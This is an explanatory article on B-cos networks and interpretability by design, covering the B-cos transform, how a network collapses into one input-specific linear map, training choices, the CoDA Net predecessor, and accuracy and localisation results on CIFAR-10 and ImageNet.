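# B-cos networks and interpretability by architectural design

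## What does it mean for a neural network to be interpretable by design?

Making a neural network interpretable by design means changing its architecture or training so that people can understand it more easily. The more common practice is to train a model for performance alone and look for an explanation afterwards. B-cos networks are one example of interpretability by design. Their layers are altered so that, for any one input, the network's whole computation is equivalent to a single linear map, a table of numbers that people can display as a picture or as coloured text. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced them for image recognition, and other researchers have since extended the method to language. Anthropic's softmax linear units and OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are also examples, although the two companies wanted a different kind of understanding from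 the one B-cos networks offer.

### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image, the input numbers are the colour values of the pixels. For text, software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and swaps each token for a list of numbers, its embedding. The basic unit of calculation is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each input number by a stored number, a weight, and adds up the products. Mathematicians call this sum the dot product. With inputs (3, 4) and weights (2, −1) it comes to 2·3 + (−1)·4 = 2. The same quantity has a geometric form:

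w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(w, x)

Here w is the list of weights and x is the list of inputs, both pictured as arrows in space. Their lengths are ‖w‖ and ‖x‖, and the cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A large output can therefore come from a good match in direction or simply from long arrows.

Most neurons then add a constant, the bias, and pass the sum through an activation function, a simple curve or bent line. ReLU, a popular choice, replaces every negative number with zero. The bend matters because a stack of purely linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step. The result is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, compare the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to its variables, whose meaning a reader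 must know to understand the code.

Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The last layer of a classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each class. A final formula converts the logits into probabilities, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. In a model that writes text, the classes are the tokens that could come next. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over many examples, to reduce a measure of error.

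Current language models use an architecture called the transformer. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which two alternating kinds of layer read from and add to. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. MLP layers, also called feedforward layers, contain neurons of the sort just described and process each token separately. These neurons cause most of the difficulty in interpreting a transformer.

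### Explaining a finished model

A moderator who uses a classifier to sort short texts into toxic and not toxic may want to know why it let a certain text pass. The moderator will usually get an attribution, which is a score for each token that indicates how much it contributed to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several ways to estimate these scores. One is to delete or mask a token and record how the output changes. Another is to compute the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to tiny changes in the token's embedding. LIME fits a small, readable model to the large model's behaviour near a single input, and Shapley methods average a token's contribution over many combinations of the other tokens. These are all post-hoc explanations, meaning that they work on a model that was trained without regard to explaining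 it. They are convenient because nobody has to modify or retrain the model.

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) open *B-cos LM* with an example of what can go wrong when explaining a conventionally trained language model. The model correctly judged two texts from HateXplain, a collection of hate-speech data, to be not toxic. They scored each word by its share in a linear summary of the model's calculation on that text. In the first text, "funny" received a negative score, as though it had counted against the verdict. In the second, the scores highlighted words such as "why" and "smell", which have little bearing on whether the text is toxic. They compare this model with a B-cos language model, which reached the same verdicts and which they offer as the remedy.

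They call the conventional model's attributions both unfaithful and harder to interpret, but these two claims need different evidence. An odd-looking highlight does not by itself prove that an explanation misrepresents the model. The model may really have given weight to "smell", in which case the highlight was accurate and the fault lay in the model. The better evidence of unfaithfulness is that the word scores do not add up to the conventional model's output, because they leave out the contribution of its biases.

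Interpretability by design moves the effort to an earlier stage, when the network is designed and trained. The method of producing explanations may still be a familiar one. Böhle and colleagues work backwards through the layers, as several post-hoc methods do, but they changed the network and trained it so that this particular calculation gives a readable result. B-cos is one of several approaches. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts existing designs under five principles: functional transparency, concept alignment, explicit modularization, latent sparsity induction and representational decomposability. Most of these concern the model's internals more than how it treats individual words.

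### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their simplest example is a model with a second component, trained on human-written explanations, that writes a sentence justifying each prediction. These sentences will be plausible, but nothing in the design makes them reflect the calculation that produced the prediction.

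The distinction matters in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, worse than one that looks like nonsense and puts the judge on guard. Jacovi and Goldberg go further in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), where they treat the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

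An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached any answer. Human ratings are also weak evidence of faithfulness, because judges who already knew how the model reasons would not need the explanation. Ratings can still measure other useful properties. Wang and colleagues, for instance, ask people separately how easily they can follow an explanation and how much they agree with it.

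Faithfulness has to be tested on the model. A common test for attributions is to erase the tokens with the highest scores and see whether the model's confidence drops, or to keep only those tokens and see whether the prediction stays the same. But a text with missing tokens is unlike the model's training data, so the model's response to it may have little to do with its response to the original. Sun describes measuring faithfulness as a problem still open in 2026, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and every test relies on a proxy. Her comparison of different kinds of highlighting gives a reason to keep the two properties separate in practice. Explanations that link pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but they showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and the drop in confidence after erasure.

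Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it, and that models described this way must face the same tests as post-hoc methods. They point to attention as a precedent. Researchers had regarded it as a built-in explanation because an attention layer computes explicit numbers for how much each token draws on the others, but later studies cast doubt on whether those numbers reflect what drives the output. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simplifies and so loses information. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, which is more useful for assessing B-cos networks than asking only whether they are faithful.

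### Which inputs counted, and which algorithm ran

Attribution relates a network's output to its input, while mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer the algorithm a network carries out from its weights and activations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model of Python code closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. A good attribution would highlight the opening mark, which is correct and useful, but it would not show how the model uses that mark. In the model, one neuron in an early layer detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another registers which kind it is. When the string is due to end, an attention layer uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second forward, which determines the closing mark.

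A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out an identifiable behaviour. Gao and colleagues treat it as a graph whose nodes are neurons and similar elementary parts, and whose edges are the nonzero weights that connect them. Finding circuits in an ordinary transformer is much harder than this example suggests. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, attribute the difficulty to the MLP layers, where a recognisable concept typically corresponds to a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A circuit traced neuron by neuron therefore soon grows too large to understand.

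Single neurons are no easier to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues mention one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. According to the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, every serious attempt to interpret neurons in image or text models beyond toy size has found some. Polysemantic neurons make it harder to work out a network's algorithm by following its connections, because a strong connection between two of them could mean any of several things.

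The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more if they can be slightly off perpendicular. Concepts stored along these directions interfere, so when one is present, others look faintly present too. This causes few problems if most concepts are absent most of the time, because interfering concepts are then seldom present together.

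Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it, according to the formula

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x is the original list, W the matrix of weights that compresses it, Wᵀ the same matrix transposed, which expands it again, and b a bias. With five features and room for two numbers, a network trained on data in which the features were usually present kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer in the training data, the networks began to store extra ones along directions no longer at right angles. A linear model never did so. The ReLU makes the difference, because together with a negative bias it can cut small amounts of interference to zero. This is firm evidence about toy networks. For real ones the paper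 leaves it very unclear what carries over, and superposition remains a hypothesis about them.

Polysemanticity is easy to confuse with superposition, which is supposed to explain it. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and it could in principle arise without superposition if a network had no more concepts than neurons but stored them along directions that do not match single neurons. A change of coordinates would then make everything readable, but Elhage and colleagues point out that no such coordinates exist under superposition.

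Researchers can pull a network's tangled concepts apart after training, or train a network with less tangling in the first place. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's series of online research articles, reported the first approach in 2023, training a second model to separate the concepts in a one-layer transformer. Gao and colleagues object that circuits found this way may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the original model's mechanism. Softmax linear units take the second approach, using a different activation function meant to push concepts onto single neurons. Weight-sparse transformers also take it, setting nearly all weights to zero so that each neuron has only a few connections.

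### Who works on what

Moritz Böhle and Bernt Schiele of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany, introduced B-cos networks in 2022 with Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. Researchers at Saarland University, also in Saarbrücken, led the later work on language models, to which Sukrut Rao of the Max Planck institute contributed. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, published softmax linear units in June 2022, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published weight-sparse transformers in November 2025. The Saarbrücken work began in computer vision, where a natural explanation is a picture of the pixels that mattered. Anthropic's researchers came to the problem through language models and safety. They hoped that understanding a model's internal structure would help people fix present faults and anticipate later ones.

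## How does a B-cos network turn its computation into an explanation?

The single linear map of a B-cos network comes from a change to the dot product in each neuron, which makes the result depend more heavily on the angle between the input and the weights. Training then aligns the rows of the map's matrix with the parts of the input that matter for the answer. ReLU networks come close to having such a map without any redesign. Each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, so for a given input the network reduces to linear steps and biases. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the method to networks for graph data, makes the same comparison. It adds that the resulting weights in a ReLU network, unlike those in a B-cos network, do not in general measure how well the network's own weights match the input.

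### From the dot product to the B-cos transform

An ordinary neuron computes w · x, which equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(w, x). Böhle and colleagues make two changes to it. They rescale the weight vector to length 1, writing the result as ŵ, and they raise the size of the cosine to a power B:

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, ŵ)|^B · sgn(cos(x, ŵ))

The last factor is 1 when the cosine is positive and −1 when it is negative, so it restores the sign that the absolute value removes. The designer chooses B before training. B must be at least 1 but need not be a whole number, and the first experiments tried values from 1 to 2.5.

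The sign of a number is the number divided by its absolute value, so one of the B cosine factors can move to the front, where it joins ‖x‖ to form an ordinary dot product:

B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

A B-cos neuron works like an ordinary neuron with a unit-length weight vector, but then multiplies the output by a factor between 0 and 1. When B is 1, the factor is always 1, so the output doesn't change.

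Because ŵ has length 1 and a cosine cannot exceed 1, the output cannot be larger than ‖x‖, the length of the input. It reaches that limit only when the weight vector and the input point in the same direction. Only the direction of the weights affects the output, so training cannot increase it by doubling the weights, as it can in an ordinary neuron, which has no such limit.

The exponent B determines how quickly a neuron's output falls as the directions of the input and weight vector diverge. If they are 60 degrees apart, the cosine is 0.5, and the neuron produces half of its maximum output at B = 1, a quarter at B = 2 and about 18% at B = 2.5. If they are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.1, it produces 10%, 1% and about 0.3%. If they are closely aligned, with a cosine of 0.9, it still produces 81% at B = 2.

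Böhle and colleagues illustrate the effect with two small problems in which one neuron has to separate a cluster of red points from other points. The red cluster is in the same place in both problems, and only the other points differ. At B = 1 the best weight vector differs greatly between the problems because it describes the boundary, which moves with the other points. At high B the best weight vector points at the red cluster in both. The journal version of the work, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023), calls such weights "angular prototypes". The neuron classifies a point as red with high confidence when the point resembles its weight vector, so there is good reason to expect that people will learn something from looking at the weights. But the illustration has only one neuron and two dimensions, so the case for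 deep networks needs a further argument about training.

*Decoupled Networks*, a 2018 paper by Weiyang Liu and colleagues, had already tested several nonlinear replacements for the dot product, including one equivalent to the B-cos transform with B = 2. Liu and colleagues aimed to improve performance, and Böhle and colleagues were the first to use the operation for interpretability.

### From many layers to one matrix

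All neurons in a layer receive the same input, a. If their unit-length weight vectors form the rows of a matrix Ŵ, then each neuron's shrinking factor multiplies its own row, and the whole layer computes

layer output = W̃(a) a, with W̃(a) = |cos(a, Ŵ)|^(B−1) ⊙ Ŵ

Here ⊙ multiplies each row of the matrix on the right by the matching factor on the left. The matrix W̃(a) depends on the input through the cosines, so the layer is a dynamic linear map. Doubling the input doubles the output, but when B is greater than 1 the layer is not linear in the usual sense, because the output for the sum of two inputs is generally not the sum of their outputs. B-cos layers can therefore model nonlinear relationships without activation functions between them, unlike ordinary linear layers.

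Multiplying a vector by one matrix and then by another gives the same result as multiplying it once by their product. A network with L layers therefore computes

f(x) = W̃_L(a_L) · … · W̃_2(a_2) · W̃_1(x) · x = W(x) x

where a_2 to a_L are the inputs that the later layers receive. The matrix W(x) has one row for each class and one column for each input number. The logit for a class is the dot product of that class's row with the input, so it is a sum of terms, one for each input number. Each term is the contribution of that number. A pixel consists of several numbers, one for each colour channel, and adding up their contributions gives one score for the pixel. Stopping the multiplication at an earlier layer gives a row of the same kind for any neuron inside the network.

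Most image networks use convolutional layers, which apply the same small weight vector, called a filter, to every patch of the image. The B-cos version applies an ordinary convolution with unit-length filters. It then divides each output by the length of the patch to get the cosine, and uses that cosine to scale the output. In matrix form, each row of W̃ corresponds to one filter at one position.

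Software can compute the row for one class with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, without writing out these very large matrices. The backward pass is like an ordinary gradient computation, except that it must treat the shrinking factors as constants, fixed at their values from the forward pass. An ordinary gradient would also include the effect of a small change in the input on the cosines.

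### An example with three neurons

Suppose a network with B = 2 has two neurons in its first layer and one output neuron, and its input is x = (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Because B = 2, the shrinking factor is the absolute value of the cosine.

The first neuron has the weight vector (1, 0):

dot product: 1·3 + 0·4 = 3

cosine: 3 / 5 = 0.6

output: 3 · 0.6 = 1.8

The second neuron has the weight vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and points in the same direction as the input:

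dot product: 0.6·3 + 0.8·4 = 5

cosine: 5 / 5 = 1

output: 5 · 1 = 5

The second neuron has reached its limit, while the first has lost two fifths of its dot product. The output neuron receives (1.8, 5), which has length √(3.24 + 25) ≈ 5.314. Its weight vector is also (0.6, 0.8):

dot product: 0.6·1.8 + 0.8·5 = 5.08

cosine: 5.08 / 5.314 ≈ 0.956

output: 5.08 · 0.956 ≈ 4.86

To find the explanation, multiply each weight vector by its shrinking factor. The first layer's rows become 0.6 · (1, 0) = (0.6, 0) and 1 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8). The output neuron's row becomes 0.956 · (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (0.574, 0.765). The product of the two layers is then

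W(x) ≈ 0.574 · (0.6, 0) + 0.765 · (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (0.803, 0.612)

and the contributions are

first input number: 0.803 · 3 ≈ 2.41

second input number: 0.612 · 4 ≈ 2.45

The contributions add up to 4.86, the network's output. The second number is larger than the first but contributes only slightly more, because the first neuron responds only to the first number.

The matrix is specific to this input. For the input (4, 3), the same calculation gives W(x) ≈ (0.94, 0.61) and an output of about 5.60, whereas applying the old matrix to the new input would give only 5.05. The ordinary gradient, which does not hold the factors constant, is about (1.23, 0.29) at (3, 4), and multiplying it by the input gives 3.68 and 1.18. These numbers also add up to 4.86, so a correct total is not enough to determine how much each input contributed.

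### How training aligns the weights

The multiplication works for any weights, including random ones that nobody could interpret, so useful explanations depend on training, and in particular on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Böhle and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns each logit z into a probability p between 0 and 1. The loss adds −log p for the correct class and −log(1 − p) for each of the others. The probabilities need not sum to 1, and the loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises.

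In a B-cos network, larger logits require better alignment because training cannot lengthen the weight vectors and the layers have no biases to raise the output. With two neurons in its first layer, the example network can produce at most 5√2 ≈ 7.07 for the input (3, 4), and it does so only if the weight vectors of all three neurons point in the same direction as their inputs. The network described above produces less because its first neuron and its output neuron are imperfectly aligned. Deeper networks also have a maximum output because each neuron has one, and they reach it only if every neuron reaches its own.

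No classifier can do this for all of its inputs. The example network would need two identical neurons in its first layer to reach 7.07, and it would then be sensitive to only one direction. Training has to find weights that give large logits for many different images of a class and small ones for images of other classes, which favours patterns that are common in the class and rare elsewhere. Raising B strengthens this alignment pressure, because poorly aligned neurons then produce smaller outputs and the network has to compensate. This argument shows which way training pushes the weights, but not how well aligned they will be when it ends. Böhle and colleagues therefore compared networks trained with different values of B on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and found that the rows of W(x) looked increasingly like the horses and cars in the images as B rose.

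The alignment pressure can also fade too early, because once a logit is large, the sigmoid is almost flat and further increases hardly change the loss. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) solved this problem in an earlier design by dividing the logits by a constant T, called the temperature. With a larger T, the network has to produce larger raw outputs to reach the same confidence, so the alignment pressure lasts longer.

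The first B-cos networks also had the opposite problem. Each layer shrinks whatever is poorly aligned, which is most things early in training, so with higher values of B the signal could fade to zero before it reached the last layer. To prevent this, Böhle and colleagues multiplied every layer's output by a constant. This doesn't harm the explanation, because multiplying by a fixed number is linear and becomes part of W(x). But they had to find suitable values by experiment. For ImageNet, a large standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, one of the settings was 100 for two families of network, 200 for another and 1,000 for a fourth.

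### What the first version removed

The B-cos transform can replace the linear part of almost any layer. To convert standard image networks, Böhle and colleagues also removed the biases, batch normalisation layers and ReLU functions.

Biases would have made the explanation incomplete, as they did for the conventional language model that Wang and colleagues examined. A network with biases computes W(x) x + b(x), where b(x) is the biases' total contribution to the output. To measure how large b(x) can be, Böhle and colleagues later trained B-cos networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of normalisation layer that kept their biases, and compared the logits of the two most likely classes for each image. With batch normalisation, biases accounted for most of the difference between the two logits, so a map of pixel contributions would have left out most of the reason for the network's choice. With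 layer normalisation, biases did not seem to play a decisive part. The first version of B-cos networks kept only one bias, a fixed number that the loss adds to every logit, outside the layers. On CIFAR-10 it was log(0.1/0.9), so a logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.1.

Batch normalisation makes deep networks easier to train. It subtracts an average from each activation, divides by a measure of spread, multiplies by one learned number and adds another. Böhle and colleagues gave two reasons for removing such layers. The added number is a bias, which a single linear summary of the network would leave out. The division can bring a weak signal back to normal size, even one that is weak because the weights are poorly aligned, and so can reduce the pressure on the weights to align.

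ReLU, by contrast, fits into a dynamic linear map because it only multiplies by 1 or 0. B-cos layers with B greater than 1 do not need it because they are already nonlinear. The first converted networks instead used MaxOut, an older technique in which each neuron consists of two units with separate weights and passes on the larger of their outputs. Only the row of the unit with the larger output enters W(x). At least one of the two units must still align with the input to produce a large output, so the pressure to align remains. ReLU would also have kept this pressure, but networks with MaxOut were much easier to train, possibly because a ReLU neuron can get stuck at zero and stop learning.

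MaxOut also allowed a fair comparison between values of B. With B = 1 and no other nonlinearity, a B-cos network would be a fixed linear map, but MaxOut makes it behave much like a conventional ReLU network. MaxOut also about doubles the number of weights, from 7.9 million to 15.8 million in DenseNet-121, a common 121-layer image network. It was optional from the start, as Böhle and colleagues also trained a version without it, which was slightly less accurate.

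### Six colour channels instead of three

Digital images usually describe each pixel by its amounts of red, green and blue, each between 0 and 1. This causes two problems for B-cos networks. First, a black pixel is (0, 0, 0), so it contributes zero whatever the weights are, and training that rewards large outputs will bias the network towards bright regions. Second, the weights for a pixel can't be reliably displayed as its colour. Alignment makes them point in the same direction as the pixel but does not determine their length, and direction alone does not identify a colour. For example, the nearly black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) points in the same direction as pure red, (1, 0, 0).

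Böhle and colleagues therefore add three channels with the inverse values, so that each pixel becomes (r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b). Black is now (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can contribute as much as white. Every colour also has its own direction, because the six values always add up to 3. The correction is not perfect, because the length of its input limits a neuron's output, and a medium grey pixel, with six values of 0.5, has a length of 1.22 compared with 1.73 for black or white.

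This lets the software translate weights back into colours. If a row of W(x) has the values 0.3 for a pixel's red channel and 0.1 for its inverse, the software rescales them to 0.75 and 0.25, so that they add up to 1, and draws the pixel with 75% red. It does the same for green and blue. Pixels with larger weights appear more opaque, and pixels whose total contribution is zero or negative do not appear. The resulting pictures show the network's effective weights without masking the image, though they can look like cut-outs of the original photograph. They leave out evidence against the class. A contribution map includes that evidence by giving each pixel a single positive or negative score.

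### The predecessor, CoDA Nets

Several of these ideas came from Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks, or CoDA Nets, which Böhle and colleagues had published a year before B-cos networks. CoDA Nets also collapse into one matrix for each input, and they already used binary cross-entropy, temperature scaling and the six colour channels. The difference lies in the neuron. A B-cos neuron has a fixed weight direction and adjusts only how strongly it counts. A CoDA neuron, which the authors call a Dynamic Alignment Unit, calculates a new weight vector for every input:

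DAU(x) = w(x) · x, with w(x) = g(ABx + b)

A and B are matrices of learned weights (this B is not the exponent), b is a bias, and g rescales the result so its length is at most 1. As in a B-cos neuron, the output cannot exceed ‖x‖ and reaches that limit only when w(x) points in the same direction as x. The linear summary still holds with the bias b, because b helps determine the weights and is never added to the output.

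Training such a unit to produce large outputs makes it store the most frequent patterns in its inputs. The number of patterns depends on the rank r, the width of the bottleneck between A and B. Böhle and colleagues demonstrated this by training a rank-3 unit on 3,072 noisy copies of three handwritten digits. The three directions that the matrix AB only rescaled were clean images of the digits. Noise differs from copy to copy, so aligning with it does not raise the average output.

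This flexibility required extra computation and memory. A and B together contain 2r times as many numbers as an ordinary neuron's weight vector, and the unit has to compute w(x) and its length separately at each position in the image. *Optimising for Interpretability* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021), an extended account of the same design, reports long training times and high memory use. To reduce both, the networks shared one matrix B among all units in a layer, which restricted what the units could respond to. The networks were custom designs with nine layers and without the shortcut connections of modern image networks. They matched standard networks on smaller benchmarks, but the first paper reported results for only 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

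The extended account describes two remedies. One is a unit that needs less computation because it divides by an upper limit on the length of w(x), which the network can calculate without computing w(x) itself. The other is a hybrid that uses a conventional network for the early layers and CoDA layers for the later ones. Hybrids could handle all of ImageNet, but they give exact contributions only for the outputs of the conventional part, not for the pixels. B-cos networks avoid this compromise because their transform takes the same inputs and the same kind of weight vector as an ordinary neuron, so developers can keep an existing architecture and replace its linear operations one by one.

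### What the journal version changed

In the journal version, Böhle and colleagues kept the transform but changed much of the surrounding network. Most of the new networks use neither MaxOut nor any other separate activation function. They also brought back normalisation layers, without biases. For a given input, dividing by the measure of spread is multiplication by a number, so it can be included in W(x) as an input-dependent factor. Subtracting an average is also linear if the average comes from the same input. After training, however, batch normalisation subtracts averages stored during training. These would act as biases, so the new version leaves them out.

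The return of normalisation weakens the original argument for alignment, since the output of a layer with poorly aligned weights can now be scaled up again. The paper does not claim that the argument carries over unchanged. Networks with normalisation could also meet the training objective in an unintended way. In some of them, including one with 18 layers, the explanations for every image highlighted the image's edges. These networks had learned to use the edges, which every image has, to raise the logits of all classes at once, so the edges in effect served as a bias. The networks then used the features of the actual object to lower the logits of the wrong classes. The explanations reflected this computation correctly but did little to show why the network had recognised a particular object.

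Subtracting the average explanation over all classes made the objects visible again. Böhle and colleagues preferred to change the training objective so that the networks would rely on positive evidence. With C classes, they set the fixed bias in the loss to log(1/(C−1)), so that a logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 1/C. For ImageNet they also changed the target probability for the wrong classes from 0 to 1/C. The best logit for a wrong class is then zero, and using evidence against the class to push the logit lower no longer reduces the loss. After this change the explanations concentrated on the objects.

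The journal version also extends the method to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a language model processes tokens. Attention layers need little change because the weighted sums they compute, with weights calculated from the input, are already a dynamic linear map. The version that performed best replaced only the final linear step of the attention calculation with a B-cos transform.

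Transformers also need information about where each patch belongs, and they usually get it from a learned list of numbers for each position, which is added to the patch. B-cos vision transformers keep this addition, which acts as a bias. Part of each logit therefore comes from the positions, and the pixel contributions no longer add up to the full logit, though they still do in the B-cos convolutional networks. Böhle and colleagues report that this did not make the explanations worse in their experiments, and they leave a design without position biases to future work.

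## How well do B-cos image models work, trained from scratch or converted?

On ImageNet, the B-cos versions of most convolutional networks come within about two percentage points of the originals' accuracy. Small vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks, a newer convolutional design, lose more. In the developers' localisation test, the built-in explanations score far above most post-hoc ones. Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2022 to 2024 and concerns image classifiers that are small by current standards. Researchers have since applied the method to language models, graph data and chest X-rays, where a flaw in the explanation maps became a serious problem.

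### The first networks

Böhle and colleagues began in 2022 with a plain network of nine convolutional layers, which they trained on CIFAR-10. With B = 2 and no MaxOut, it classified 91.5% of the test images correctly. A ResNet-20 reaches 91.2%. ResNets are a family of conventional networks whose shortcut connections let signals skip layers, and the number gives the count of layers. MaxOut raised the B-cos network's accuracy to 93.2%, about the same as a ResNet-56 (93.0%). Böhle and colleagues then varied B in the MaxOut version:

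| B | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 |

Accuracy is highest at B = 1.25. It is 0.6 points lower at B = 2 and 1.4 points lower at B = 2.5, but the explanations locate objects better at high B. B = 2 became the usual setting.

B-cos versions of four standard architectures were trained from scratch on ImageNet and evaluated by top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest logit belongs to the correct class. The B-cos VGG-11, a simple stack of 11 layers, reached 69.6%, slightly more than the standard network's 69.0%. The other three B-cos networks were less accurate than their standard versions: 71.7% against 73.3% for ResNet-34, 73.3% against 74.4% for DenseNet-121, and 75.4% against 77.3% for Inception-v3.

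The standard and B-cos networks in this comparison were not trained equally. The standard networks came pretrained from a software library, while the B-cos networks were trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) with one simple recipe. When Böhle and colleagues trained the B-cos DenseNet-121 for 200 epochs with a better schedule, it matched the standard network's 74.4%. But the standard network might also have improved with longer training, and the B-cos network had about twice as many weights because of MaxOut. So the experiments show that networks without ReLU or batch normalisation can do well on ImageNet, but they do not isolate the B-cos transform's own effect on accuracy.

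### Larger networks and transformers

Most networks in the journal version don't use MaxOut, which makes the comparison of sizes fairer. Böhle and colleagues trained eleven convolutional B-cos networks for 90 epochs, the library's default. All eleven scored below their standard versions, with gaps ranging from 0.2 percentage points for ResNet-50 (75.9%) to 2.0 for ResNeXt-50 (75.6%).

They link this gap to the missing biases. When they also trained the standard networks without biases, the B-cos versions did better in nine of the eleven cases. But some of these bias-free baselines look weak. The standard ResNet-101 reached only about 70.1% without biases, less than the much smaller ResNet-34 at about 72.2%, so its training may have gone badly. A developer choosing between networks would compare the B-cos version with the standard one that has biases.

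A longer training recipe, with 600 epochs and more random alteration of the images, raised the B-cos ResNet-152 from 76.6% to 80.2%. Standard networks also benefit from this recipe, and the standard ResNet-152 stayed 2.1 points ahead. The gap was wider for ConvNeXt, at 5.0 points for the tiny version and 4.4 for the base version. Böhle and colleagues note that other researchers had tuned the recipe for standard ConvNeXt networks, and expect similar tuning to help the B-cos versions.

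The comparison is cleaner for vision transformers because the B-cos and standard models used the same training recipe. The accuracy gap was much smaller for larger models. The tiny B-cos transformer, ViT-Ti, reached 60.0%, 10.3 points below its standard counterpart. ViT-S was 5.2 points below its counterpart, and the two largest, ViT-B and ViT-L, were within a point of theirs. Böhle and colleagues also tested transformers with a convolutional stem, four convolutional layers that process the image first. The stem cut the gap to 5.3 points for ViT-Ti and 1.2 for ViT-S, and nearly eliminated it for the larger models.

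### The grid pointing game

The grid pointing game tests attribution maps on artificial images in which the evidence for each class should lie in one place. Böhle and colleagues start with images that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence. They tile nine of them, all from different classes, into a 3 × 3 grid and give the grid to the network as one large image. Next they compute an attribution map for one of the nine classes and measure how much of the positive attribution falls on that class's tile:

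score = positive attribution on the correct tile / positive attribution on the whole grid

If a map for "goldfinch" puts 60 units of attribution on the goldfinch tile and 20 on the other tiles, its score is 60/80, or 75%. A map that spread its attribution evenly over the nine tiles would score 1/9, about 11%. The researchers repeat the calculation for each class in each of 500 grids. Before scoring, they smooth most of the maps over squares of 15 × 15 pixels to better account for negative contributions.

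Transformers need a different test because attention can mix information from all the tiles at every layer. Böhle and colleagues slide the transformer across the grid in overlapping windows of normal image size, and use 2 × 2 grids to save computation. An even spread of attribution over a 2 × 2 grid scores 25%, so the transformers' scores are not comparable with those of the convolutional networks.

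The table gives some of the average scores, in per cent. Integrated Gradients is a common post-hoc method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral image, often a black one, to the real one. Its scores here are calculated from the differences that Böhle and colleagues report.

| Network | Even spread | B-cos, built-in explanation | B-cos, Integrated Gradients | Standard network, Integrated Gradients |
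|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 11 | 85.6 | 59.2 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 11 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 11 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| ViT-B | 25 | 74.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 25 | 86.5 | 57.9 | 42.0 |

The built-in explanations also did better than six other post-hoc methods on the two networks that Böhle and colleagues examined most closely, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201. GradCAM, which uses the activations of a late layer, scored well too, but it explains only part of the network and produces much coarser maps. Attention Rollout, which multiplies a transformer's attention matrices, scored no better than a map spread evenly over the image because it gives the same map for every class.

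Most post-hoc methods scored higher on B-cos networks than on standard ones. This suggests that the improvement comes partly from how B-cos training changes the networks, not only from a better way of explaining them. However, training for higher accuracy did not always improve the explanations. The 600-epoch recipe raised the B-cos ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.6 points but lowered its localisation score from 90.2% to 86.2%.

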